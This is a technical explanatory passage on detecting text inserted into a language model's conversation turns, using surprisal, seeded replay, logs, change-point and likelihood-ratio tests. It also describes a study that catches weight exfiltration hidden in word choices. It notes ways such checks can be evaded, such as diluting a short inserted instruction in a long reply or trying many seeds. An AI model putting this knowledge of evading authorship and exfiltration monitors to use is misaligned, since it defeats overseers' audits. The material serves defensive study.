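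The tagged messages came from GPT-5.2, so Claude was right to disown them, and the table contains no false positives. But if a tool attached such a tag to Claude's own messages, Claude's stated reason would lead it to reject those too. A checker that scores tokens would make a similar mistake, because a long run of encoded characters after a finished sentence is extremely improbable. The mistake would be to disown the whole message because software inserted the tag. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers inspect the raw requests before drawing conclusions from a model's claims about authorship.

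### Rounding, hardware and compressed weights

Even if the text and the context are identical, rounding can still shift the probabilities from run to run, because the order of the additions varies. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes a 2025 analysis by the company Thinking Machines that attributes this mostly to changes in batch size. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and its size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The usual explanation had been that a graphics processor's many cores finish in unpredictable order. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks are used.

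This noise mostly matters where two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines ran Qwen-3-235B a thousand times without any random draws and got 80 different answers. According to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then split 992 to 8. A tiny rounding difference can swap the model's first and second choices only if their probabilities are almost equal, so neither has a high surprisal.

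Karvonen and colleagues' measurements support this. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write about 400,000 tokens under each of several conditions, at temperature 1 with a nucleus of 0.95 and top-k of 50, and then scored all the tokens on one reference setup. They generated the random numbers for sampling from a seed, a starting value that lets software reproduce the same sequence, so they could also check whether the reference setup would have drawn the same tokens.

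| How the text was written | Same token drawn | Mean surprisal (nats) | Surprisal exceeded by 1 token in 100 | Tokens outside the permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference setup | 99% | 0.50 | 4.22 | 0.04% |
| Different graphics processor | 99% | 0.51 | 4.22 | 0.04% |
| Different serving software | 99% | 0.51 | 4.23 | 0.05% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 97% | 0.52 | 4.24 | 0.25% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 0.56 | 4.34 | 0.92% |
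| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.62 | 4.61 | 0.85% |
| Different seed | 76% | 0.51 | 4.28 | 0.04% |

(The two surprisal columns leave out the tokens in the last column.)

Changing the processor or the serving software makes almost no difference to a surprisal cue with a fixed threshold. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, shifts the model's probabilities a little. Even at 4 bits, it raises the average surprisal less than a small error in the assumed temperature does.

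The test for tokens that the software could not have drawn is more fragile. Even when nothing has changed, rounding puts about one genuine token in 2,500 outside the permitted set. If a 4-bit copy of the model wrote the text, about one token in 110 falls outside it. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was noisier. When it had written the text with different serving software, 95% of tokens matched and about one in 420 fell outside the set.

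A party that controls both passes can eliminate the rounding noise. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because one program writes the model's answers and another scores them again for training. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes a training run on Qwen3 1.7B in which the two programs' probabilities matched to the last bit. A checker that doesn't know which machine wrote the text can't count on an exact match.

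Replacing the model with a newer version is a bigger change than compressing it, and it also makes it less clear which text counts as the model's own. If a conversation begins with one version and continues with its successor, the successor did not write the earlier turns, but no outsider inserted them and the user may think of both versions as the same assistant. Wang and colleagues avoided this issue when they tested Claude models on whole transcripts by leaving out transcripts by other Claude models, so as not to penalise a model for failing to tell nearly identical sources apart.

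### Faults in the serving software

In the summer of 2025, users complained that Claude's replies had got worse. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company closed the case on September 17 and published a technical postmortem. The postmortem describes three overlapping faults (summarised in InfoQ, 2025).

One was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers that caused errors while the model was generating tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware, also made the software select the wrong tokens as the most likely ones. It affected requests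 to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The postmortem traces the stray Thai and Chinese characters to the misconfigured servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Karvonen and colleagues' brief account conflates this problem with the compiler bug. When a faulty server wrote a Thai character in an English answer, that character could have been a likely token under the server's own probabilities. A correctly configured server reading the same answer would give the character almost no probability, so a surprisal cue would wrongly indicate that Claude hadn't written the turn.

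The cue would have correctly signaled a problem, and an engineer might well want that alarm, as long as nobody takes it to mean that a person edited the reply. Faults like these also make false positive rates estimated on a healthy system less reliable, because they occur without warning and can affect many conversations at once.

### Replaying the draw

If the service records the random numbers it used, an outside checker can work out which token those numbers should have produced. This is a better test than checking whether the token was unlikely.

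In the textbook example, *of* had a probability of 0.02 after "So long and thanks for all", and it occupies the interval from 0.98 to 1 in the range between 0 and 1. If the recorded random number was 0.99, the software had to choose *of*, so its surprisal of 3.9 nats is no longer a reason to doubt that the model produced it.

Many servers, including those that run vLLM, draw tokens by an equivalent method called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the software generates a random number $g_v$ from a particular bell-like curve with a long right tail, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. At temperature 1,

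$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_v \left( \ln p_v + g_v \right)$$

and each token wins with exactly its own probability. For the dog's name, *Max* starts at −0.11 and *Biscuit* at −6.91. If the noise is −0.5 for *Max* and 7.2 for *Biscuit*, the totals are −0.61 and 0.29, and *Biscuit* wins unless some other name does better still.

To replay the draw, the checker regenerates the noise from the recorded seed. It doesn't write a reply of its own, because a single mismatch would send that reply down a different path and make everything after it useless for comparison. It gives the network the finished text, gets the distributions at all positions in one pass, and finds the token $\hat{t}$ that should have won at each. Karvonen and colleagues' score for the token actually present, $t^*$, is then

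$$\delta = \left( \ln p_{\hat{t}} + g_{\hat{t}} \right) - \left( \ln p_{t^*} + g_{t^*} \right)$$

A token that should have won scores zero, however unlikely it was.

Suppose someone inserts a token without knowing the noise. The chance that the noise happens to select that very token is the token's probability under the model. An inserted *Biscuit* passes one time in a thousand, and *scarf* in place of *the* one time in a million. The replay is therefore most conclusive for the unlikely tokens that cause a surprisal cue so much trouble. It is weak on likely ones, as the last row of the table shows. With the wrong seed, Llama still matched on 76% of tokens, because at most positions one token wins whatever the noise. (The surprisals in that row barely differ from the reference, so a surprisal cue would see nothing amiss.)

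Even if each token in a planted 30-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage will match only about 4% of the time. But a checker can't require a perfect match, because a genuine passage of that length, matching on 99% of tokens, would fail about a quarter of the time. The size of the gap helps distinguish the two. On Llama, 99.9% of genuine tokens within the permitted set had a gap of 0.15 or less on every honest setup, whereas an inserted *Biscuit* would have a gap of about 6.9 on average. The margin was smaller on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where one genuine token in a thousand had a gap above 4 when the text was generated on a different type of processor.

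### What the error rates look like

Karvonen and colleagues used text from honest setups to set a threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine token batches. They summarise detection by AUC, which for a full comparison is the chance that a wrong batch scores worse than a right one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B text drawn with the wrong seed, the AUC was 0.57 for a single token, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.87 for ten tokens, 0.98 for thirty and 0.9999 for a hundred. This is a hard test because the model itself wrote the "wrong" text and only the random numbers differ, so text by another author should usually be easier to detect.

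When the service hasn't recorded the seed, the fallback is average surprisal, which needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantization. It is also easy to fool, since a provider running a compressed model can adjust the temperature until the average matches the expected value.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use replay to detect whether an intruder who controls a server is smuggling out the model's weights by hiding them in the choice of words. The service logs every input, output and seed, and a separate, isolated server replays a random sample to check whether the model would have drawn each token. They estimate how likely the recorded seed was to produce each token, allowing for rounding noise, and flag tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. At about 2% of positions,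 the noise means that more than one token could have been drawn.

Their estimate isn't perfectly calibrated. In the experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. They therefore also look at a token's rank in the model's original ordering, and treat a failed token as dangerous only if its rank is low too. This lowers the false positive rate for their purpose, but it brings back some of the original problem, because a genuine but unlikely token that fails because of rounding is still treated as dangerous. The overall false positive rate is also unclear, since the abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%.

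All of this assumes that the checker has the model's weights and can recreate the original conditions. A replay without the hidden reasoning would fail on *Biscuit* just as the surprisal cue did. So the record has to include the full context, the tokens, the sampling settings and the model version. The person who might have inserted text must also have no control over the seed, because someone who can try a few thousand seeds will probably find one that draws *Biscuit*.

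### Plain logs

A service that keeps that much could also keep a copy of what the model wrote. A checker could then compare a turn with the copy to see whether somebody changed the turn later. Like Anthropic's check for changes before a block of reasoning, this comparison uses no probabilities, so an unlikely token causes no false alarm. It also works for text from the faulty servers, because the copy includes the Thai character, whereas a replay on a healthy server would produce a mismatch.

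Logs must be protected from the person who might edit the conversation, and they must mark where a prefill ends and the model's own words begin. Otherwise, a curly brace that the developer prefilled will look like part of the model's output. The main reason to use replay is that it can reveal whether the server recorded something the model never produced, which a log can't. Rinberg and colleagues use both logs and replay, and they assume that nobody can alter the log undetected.

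Some methods store a compact fingerprint of the network's internal states alongside the text. These methods are good at showing which model processed the text, and Karvonen and colleagues' version can detect a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens. But they can't prove who wrote the text, because a provider could run the model over any text and record valid fingerprints.

Mathematical proofs that a server ran the computation correctly would be stronger, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) therefore proposes proving only a random sample of requests. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests, and the check detects only 1% of those but never flags an honest one, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider. With a false positive rate of even 0.1% per audit, those 3,000 audits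 would also produce about three false alarms, as many as the expected number of real detections. Random audits are also poorly suited to settling a dispute about one particular turn, because the sample will probably have missed it.

A model reading its own earlier turn can't use any of these methods by itself, because it has no records to check and can't rerun the version of itself that wrote the turn. The context may not show that an application has removed the model's reasoning or changed its instructions. A developer could add a note to confirm that the turn is genuine, but the note is also text in the context, and anyone who can edit the turn can probably write the note too.

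## Why long responses almost always contain a suspicious token

If one token above the surprisal threshold is enough to classify a whole turn as someone else's text, a low false positive rate per token can become a very high one per turn. A cue that misjudges only one genuine token in a thousand will average at least one error per reply in replies of a thousand tokens or more, and many replies are that long.

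### One mistake per thousand tokens

Let $\alpha$ be the false positive rate per token and $n$ the number of tokens in a genuine reply. Suppose for now that a false alarm at one token doesn't affect the chance of a false alarm at any other. Each token passes with probability $1-\alpha$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

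At a rate of 0.001, the cue disowns 63% of genuine replies of 1,000 tokens and 99.995% of those of 10,000 tokens.

| False positive rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When a cue makes one mistake per reply on average, about 63% of replies contain at least one. A chat model can reach that average within a paragraph. In Karvonen and colleagues' reference setup, about one in 100 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own tokens had a surprisal above 4.22 nats, so a cue with that threshold would misclassify roughly 63% of the model's 100-token replies as someone else's text.

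The same arithmetic applies to turns. If a cue leads a model to mistake 1% of its own turns for someone else's text, there is a 63% chance that the model will make this mistake at least once in a hundred-turn coding session.

### What a stricter threshold misses

To limit false alarms to 1% of 1,000-token replies, the rate per token has to be about 0.00001. The Bonferroni correction gives this figure by dividing the acceptable error, 0.01, by the number of tokens. The limit holds even if false alarms depend on one another, because the chance of at least one can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

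A false-alarm rate this low may require a much higher threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit from vocabulary size guarantees the rate only at a threshold of 23 nats, a probability of one in ten billion. That threshold would not flag *scarf* in place of *the*, at 13.8 nats. A developer could probably justify a lower threshold by measuring the rate on the model's own text, but would need a lot of it. Karvonen and colleagues scored about 400,000 tokens per condition, and a sample of that size would contain only about four false alarms at this rate.

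Raising the threshold to reduce false positives makes subtler insertions harder to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each token's excess surprisal (its surprisal minus the entropy at that position) follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nat, centred on zero for genuine tokens and on 3 nats for inserted ones. A false positive rate of 0.001 requires a threshold of 3.1 nats, which detects 46% of single inserted tokens. A rate of 0.00001 requires a threshold of 4.3 nats, which detects only 10%. If someone inserts ten such tokens and one flagged token is enough, the same increase in the threshold lowers the detection rate from 99.8% to 66%.

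### Averaging over the whole reply

A checker could instead compare the reply's mean surprisal with its mean entropy. A single odd token would then have little effect: in a 1,000-token reply, one *Biscuit* at 6.9 nats raises the mean surprisal by about 0.007 nats.

Excess surprisal averages zero at every position, so tokens above and below expectation tend to cancel out. This is why the two means converged in the longer replies in Yang and colleagues' study. If excess surprisal has a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, the two means typically differ by about 0.1 nats over 100 tokens and 0.03 nats over 1,000.

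Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove a limit on this gap for any length of text. If the model wrote $N$ tokens using a vocabulary of $K$, then

$$P\left(|\bar{s}-\bar{H}| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left[-\frac{Nt}{2c\ln K}\,\min\left(1,\frac{t}{c\ln K}\right)\right]$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean surprisal, $\bar{H}$ is the mean entropy, $t$ is the gap the checker tolerates, and $c$ is a constant of about 8.2. The chance of exceeding the tolerance shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof doesn't assume that tokens are independent. It needs only that the expected excess at each position is zero given everything before it, much as a gambler in a fair game can change the stakes after each round without changing the odds.

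This bound is very conservative because it holds for every possible distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a tolerance of 1 nat, it guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1% only after about 94,000 tokens.

Capping the surprisals gives a much more useful guarantee. In an appendix, Radvand and colleagues count any surprisal above 6.9 nats as 6.9, then add a correction at each position so that the expected score still equals the entropy. Suppose another author's text scores 1 nat per token higher than the model's own, and the checker sets the threshold halfway between the two. Then 506 tokens are enough to keep both false positives and misses to 1%, and 726 tokens are enough to keep both to 0.1%. If the difference is only half a nat, the checker needs four times as much text.

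Their experiments used shorter passages. Three models each continued the first 30 tokens of human-written texts, 500 from each of three collections, to make passages of 300 tokens. One of the models, GPT-NeoX Erebus, had trained on stories and novels. The researchers set the threshold so that the test credited at most 1% of the human texts to the model. At that threshold, it disowned the following shares of the model's own texts:

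| Model | News | Wikipedia paragraphs | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 3% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus (20B) | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen (32B) | 0% | 28% | 0% |

(Radvand and colleagues use "false positive" for a human text credited to the model, which is a miss in the terms used here.)

Averaging works well on most of these texts, but it would reject more than a quarter of Qwen's own Wikipedia-style passages. Human and model writing are hard to tell apart on factual subjects, so a threshold that excludes nearly all the human text also excludes much of the model's. More text helps only up to a point. In most cases, the test needed between 30 and 150 tokens to bring the share of a model's own texts it recognised within two percentage points of the share at 150 tokens.

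### Short insertions in long replies

In those experiments, a single author wrote everything after the opening. Averaging works much less well when someone inserts a phrase into a long genuine reply, because the genuine tokens dilute the phrase's effect on the average.

Suppose someone inserts $m$ tokens, each $d$ nats above expectation, into a reply of $n$ tokens. They raise the total surprisal by $md$. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ per token, chance variation in the total grows as $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the insertion stands out by

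$$z = \frac{md}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations. Ten tokens at 3 nats each add 30 nats. With a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, that is 3 standard deviations in a reply of 100 tokens but only 0.95 in a reply of 1,000.

If the checker accepts false alarms on 1% of genuine replies, it will detect the insertion about 75% of the time in the shorter reply and 8% in the longer one. To stand out by 3 standard deviations again, the insertion would have to grow to 32 tokens in the longer reply, or to 100 tokens in a reply of 10,000. Someone can therefore hide a short instruction from this test by putting it in a long reply.

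### Windows and cumulative sums

A sliding window is a compromise between judging single tokens and averaging the whole reply. The checker averages the scores of a few neighbouring tokens, moves along by one token, and repeats. When a ten-token window covers exactly the ten inserted tokens, its average is 9.5 standard deviations above expectation, however long the reply is.

But the checker now has many chances to raise a false alarm. A 1,000-token reply contains 991 ten-token windows, so keeping false alarms to 1% of replies requires a threshold of about 4.3 standard deviations instead of 2.3. If the checker doesn't know an insertion's length and tries every possible stretch, it makes about 500,000 comparisons and needs a threshold of 5.5. The ten-token insertion would still be easy to detect. These thresholds are somewhat stricter than necessary because overlapping windows share most of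 their tokens.

A more serious problem is that short windows don't follow a bell curve. Consider ten positions in a row where the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001. About one time in a hundred, it will draw an unlikely token in at least one of them. The window will then be almost 10 standard deviations above expectation, slightly further out than the inserted phrase. Anyone who used a bell curve to set the threshold would expect this practically never to happen.

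The width of the window also matters, because narrow windows are noisy and wide ones mix the two authors near a boundary. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) smooth token scores to find which parts of a document a model wrote, and they choose a window width for each token. Their method averages the scores over increasingly wide windows, calculates an error range for each average, and picks the widest window whose range overlaps the ranges of all the narrower ones. In a case study of a jointly written abstract, it correctly identified the author of 94% of tokens.

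However, the method then splits the tokens into two groups at the threshold that makes the scores within each group most alike. This is reasonable for a document known to have two authors, but the method does it even if one author wrote everything, so it would attribute some of the tokens in a wholly genuine reply to someone else.

A cumulative sum doesn't require a fixed width. In a simple version, the checker keeps a running total of excess surprisal, subtracts an allowance at each token, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. With an allowance of 1.5 nats, the total usually stays low on genuine text, while the ten inserted tokens add about 15 nats.

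Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, use a related statistic that compares the average scores on either side of a possible boundary:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{ab}{a+b}}\;|\bar{x}_a-\bar{x}_b|$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of scores on the two sides, and $\bar{x}_a$ and $\bar{x}_b$ are their averages. Suppose the ten inserted tokens are tokens 501 to 510 of a 1,000-token reply. If the checker compares the first half of the reply with the second, $C$ is only 0.95, because the second half's average also includes 490 genuine tokens. If it compares tokens 491 to 500 with tokens 501 to 510, $C$ is 6.7. Li and colleagues therefore try many random stretches of text and pick the shortest one in which the statistic exceeds the threshold.

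They prove that this recovers the right number of boundaries, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$d^2L \ge c\,\sigma^2\ln(N/\delta)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the authors' average scores, $L$ is the length of the shortest segment, $N$ is the number of scores, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. If there are no boundaries, the method finds none with the same probability, so $\delta$ limits the false positive rate per text.

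The logarithm accounts for searching in many places, and it grows slowly. At $\delta = 0.01$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens makes the shortest insertion covered by the guarantee a fifth longer. With an average over the whole reply, the insertion would have to become more than three times as long. The proof assumes that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which may not be true of raw surprisals.

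Li and colleagues also tested sentence-level detection on documents with exactly one boundary between human and model text. Judging each sentence separately produced an average of 6.8 extra boundaries per news article and 12.5 per story. The basic change-point method produced about one extra boundary per document in both cases, but even one in a genuine reply would be a false alarm.

Each check made while the model is writing a reply also adds a chance of error, so a threshold that gives a 1% error rate for one check at the end will give a higher rate if the checker applies it after every token. Some likelihood-ratio tests stay valid at any length despite repeated checks.

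### Why unlikely tokens may come in clusters

The calculations for individual tokens so far assume that false alarms are independent, but in real text an unlikely token can change the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that follow.

G. and Lindsey measured this by adding one token to a fixed context and computing the entropy of the next prediction. They chose tokens ranging from the model's first choice to much less likely ones. The relative change in entropy followed a roughly straight line:

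$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{s-H}{H}+\beta$$

where $s$ is the added token's surprisal, and $H$ and $H'$ are the entropies before and after it. The more a token's surprisal exceeded the entropy, the more uncertain the model became about the next token. Higher entropy makes room for more unlikely tokens, so one unlikely draw can lead to another.

The same relationship explains why entropy stayed about level at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at high temperatures as the text grew in G. and Lindsey's test of a base model. At temperature 1, surprisal equals entropy on average, so increases and decreases in entropy should roughly cancel out. At high temperatures, the sampled tokens are more surprising than the model's own probabilities imply. Clusters can still occur when average entropy is level, because stretches of low and high entropy can balance each other.

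A larger experiment found that base models' entropy rises as they generate text, even at temperature 1. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, used 5,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset, with continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. Their base models included a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. On human text, the models' average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly. G. and Lindsey could easily have missed a gradual rise with only 20 continuations per temperature, so Cao and colleagues' result deserves more weight. It also agrees with *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), which reported rising entropy in text from GPT-2.

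Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a simplified model in which every later prediction becomes much more uncertain once the context includes a token that the language model saw only once in training. The rise was about the same in larger and smaller models on Wikipedia articles and stories, but larger models showed less of it on code. If a surprisal cue has a fixed threshold, the rise probably makes false alarms more frequent towards the end of a long text. Lower temperatures and chat training both reduced entropy, so the problem may be smaller for a typical assistant.

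An unlikely token doesn't always make the next token less certain. Radvand and colleagues give the example of a model continuing "The sun". Several words could follow *is*, including *shining*, *bright* and *hot*. But if the model picks the less likely *also*, the next word is almost certainly *rises*, as in the title of Hemingway's novel. ZAYA1-8B's output likewise continued almost as before after its stray characters.

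*Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores when the scores are based on token probabilities, though the pattern is weaker near the beginning of a text.

Clustering reduces the share of replies that contain a false alarm. Suppose false alarms occur at an average rate of one per 1,000 tokens but come in groups of five. A 1,000-token reply then has about an 18% chance of containing any, compared with 63% if they occurred independently. That helps a cue that flags single tokens, but each group looks like an inserted phrase, which is what windows and cumulative sums are meant to find. Li and colleagues extend their guarantee to dependent scores, provided that the dependence fades with distance, but the stronger the dependence, the longer or more surprising an insertion must be to be detected.

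A developer can avoid the independence assumption by setting the threshold on whole replies. The developer runs the complete test on, say, 1,000 genuine replies of similar length and type, records the highest score in each, and chooses a threshold that only ten of them exceed. This gives a false positive rate of about 1% per turn, which accounts for clusters, drift and repeated testing. That rate applies only to replies like those in the sample, so a threshold set on short factual answers could fail badly on long stories.

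## Scores that allow for the model's own uncertainty

A threshold set on whole genuine replies can get the overall error rate right, but it treats every position alike. A surprisal of 6.9 nats counts the same whether the model was choosing among a thousand plausible names or finishing a word that was almost certain. A checker with access to the model's full distribution can allow for this difference by subtracting the surprisal expected at that position, calculating how often the model would draw a token at least as improbable, or comparing how likely the model and another author were to write the token.

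For the dog's name, where *Max* has a probability of 0.9 and a hundred other names have 0.001 each, the scores come out as follows:

| Score | *Max* | *Biscuit*, or any other rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.11 nats | 6.91 nats |
| Excess surprisal | −0.68 nats | 6.12 nats |
| Standardised excess surprisal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| Tail probability | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio, if the other author picks all 101 names equally often | 0.011 | 9.9 |

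### Excess surprisal

Subtracting the entropy helps most where every option is improbable. If the model gives a thousand names a probability of 0.001 each, every name has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The entropy is also 6.9 nats, so each name's excess surprisal is zero, but a fixed surprisal threshold of 6.9 nats would classify them all as someone else's text. Subtraction lowers the score for the dog's name much less, because the entropy there is only 0.79 nats and *Biscuit* still has an excess of 6.12.

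It is hard to say whether 6.12 nats is a lot, since surprisal varies more at some positions than at others. Standardising deals with this by dividing the excess by its standard deviation at that position:

$$z = \frac{s - H}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_v p_v\left(-\ln p_v - H\right)^2$$

For the dog's name, $\sigma$ is 2.04 nats, which puts *Biscuit* exactly 3 standard deviations above expectation. If scores were normally distributed, one that high would occur about once in 740 draws, but here it occurs once in ten. If a checker flagged every token at 3 standard deviations or more as someone else's text, its false positive rate at this position would be 74 times the 0.13% per token that a normal distribution implies.

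The trouble is that surprisal can take only two values here. Whenever that is so, and the rare tokens have a total probability of $R$, each of them scores

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}}$$

however improbable it is individually. If the same 10% were spread over a hundred thousand tokens at one in a million each, their surprisal would double to 13.8 nats and their standardised score would still be 3.

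Cantelli's inequality limits how far wrong the bell curve can be. For any distribution, the chance of scoring $k$ standard deviations or more above the mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$. At $k=3$ that is 10%, so the dog's name example is the worst case. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 0.1% per token, a checker would need a threshold of 31.6 standard deviations. A position where two tokens have probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 reaches that score on one draw in a thousand.

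If a checker adds up the excess over many tokens and divides by the standard deviation of the total, the resulting score follows a bell curve more closely. Over ten positions like the dog's name, the total has a 1.3% chance of being at least 3 standard deviations above expectation, and over a hundred positions the chance is about 0.5%. The score is therefore reasonable for long passages, but a checker shouldn't use a bell curve to interpret it for a single token or a short phrase.

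### Tail probability

The tail probability answers the question about frequency directly. It adds up the probabilities of the observed token and of every token that is no more likely:

$$\tau(x) = \sum_{v:\, p_v \le p_x} p_v$$

For *Biscuit* this is 0.10, the false positive rate of a cue that disowns every rare name.

A cutoff on this score limits the error rate at any position. Suppose a checker disowns every token whose tail probability is at most $\alpha$, and consider the likeliest token that it disowns. That token's tail probability is the combined probability of all the disowned tokens, and it is at most $\alpha$. So the false positive rate per token is at most $\alpha$, whatever the shape of the distribution. (In statistical terms, the tail probability is a p-value for the hypothesis that the model drew the token.)

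With this calibration and a cutoff of 0.05, the checker will never flag a dog's name as someone else's text, even if somebody inserted it. The checker can also miss a token with very high surprisal. If *scarf* sits in a flat tail of a hundred thousand tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, it too has a tail probability of 0.10. The checker can catch *scarf* where *the* has a probability of 0.999, because all the other tokens together have only 0.001, so *scarf* scores at most 0.001.

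### Breaking ties

The tail probability of a dog's name is either 0.10 or 1, with nothing in between. A checker that wants a false positive rate of 5% has to settle for zero or accept 10%. Random tie-breaking fills the gap. The checker generates a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and counts only that fraction of the tokens tied with the observed one:

$$u(x) = \sum_{v:\, p_v < p_x} p_v \; + \; U \sum_{v:\, p_v = p_x} p_v$$

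A rare name now scores somewhere between 0 and 0.10, and *Max* somewhere between 0.10 and 1. Rare names make up a tenth of the draws and fill a tenth of the range, so a self-sampled token is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.05 labels exactly 5% of the model's own draws as someone else's, all of them rare names. The drawback is that chance alone determines which half of the rare names get that label, so two checks of the same *Biscuit* could give different results.

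The more important advantage of the uniform scores is that they are independent of one another across a whole reply, even though the tokens aren't. This is because a self-sampled token's score has the same uniform distribution at every position, whatever came before. One unlikely draw may leave the model less certain and lead to more unlikely draws, but the tail probability reflects the new uncertainty, so a cluster of high surprisals needn't be a cluster of low scores. The formula for false alarms by length, which assumed independence, is therefore exact for these scores.

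Because the scores are independent, they are also easy to combine. One token with a score of 0.10 is no reason for suspicion, but if ten tokens in a row score 0.10, their product is $10^{-10}$. The chance that ten genuine tokens give a product that small is about 0.0008.

These scores have to be computed from the distribution that the software actually sampled from. Changing the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of probability but changes the tail totals. At a temperature of 1.5, the correct tail probability of a rare name is 0.52. A checker that assumed a temperature of 1 would report 0.10, and with a cutoff of 0.10 it would reject 52% of genuine names. At a temperature of 0.7, the correct figure is 0.006, and the same checker would miss how unusual the name was. With nucleus sampling at 0.95, the rare names that remain should score 0.053 and the removed ones should score zero.

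### The other author

Surprisal, excess surprisal and tail probability all describe the model alone. None of them shows whether anyone else would have been likelier to write the token. The likelihood ratio makes that comparison. If $r$ is the distribution of a supposed other author and $p$ is the model's, it is

$$\frac{r(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

and its value for *Biscuit* depends heavily on who that author is:

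| The other author's habits | Probability of *Biscuit* | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Calls half of all dogs *Biscuit* | 0.5 | 500 |
| Picks all 101 names equally often | 0.0099 | 9.9 |
| Names dogs as the model does | 0.001 | 1 |
| Picks *Max* 99% of the time and the rest equally | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

*Biscuit* has the same surprisal, 6.9 nats, in every row. If the other author has the same habits as the model, the name is no evidence either way. If the other author favors *Max* even more than the model does, the name is evidence that the model wrote it. An unlikely token is evidence of insertion only if the other author was more likely than the model to choose it, and anyone who uses surprisal as a cue is assuming that this is the case.

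The checker scores a passage by multiplying the ratios of its tokens. Suppose three dogs need names and the alternative is the author who picks each name equally often. One rare name gives a ratio of 9.9, two give 98, and three give 970.

### A bound that holds at any length

The running product has a property that per-token scores lack. When the model is really the author, each new token multiplies the product by a number that averages 1:

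$$\sum_v p_v \, \frac{r_v}{p_v} = \sum_v r_v = 1$$

When the author picks each option with equal probability, nine draws in ten multiply the product by 0.011 and one in ten multiplies it by 9.9. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and stakes everything on each token, betting at fair odds that the model isn't the author.

Such a gambler may get lucky for a while, but there is a limit to how often. Suppose the checker disowns the reply if the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$. List every text on which it does so for the first time at the last token. On each of these texts the other author's probability is at least $1/\alpha$ times the model's, so $p(x) \le \alpha\, r(x)$. A reply can begin with at most one text on the list, because each ends at the first crossing, and the probabilities therefore add:

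$$P(\text{the product ever reaches } 1/\alpha) = \sum_{x} p(x) \le \alpha \sum_{x} r(x) \le \alpha$$

A threshold of 100 keeps the false positive rate per turn to at most 1% for a reply of any length, even if the checker tests after every token and can stop at any point. If it keeps one running product through a conversation, the 1% limit covers all the turns together. The argument doesn't assume independent tokens or a normal distribution.

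This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 work. Under Markov's inequality, an older result, a single fair bet doubles a gambler's money at most half the time. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the chance of *ever* doubling it in a series of fair bets, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also describes it as Markov's inequality extended to hold at all times simultaneously.

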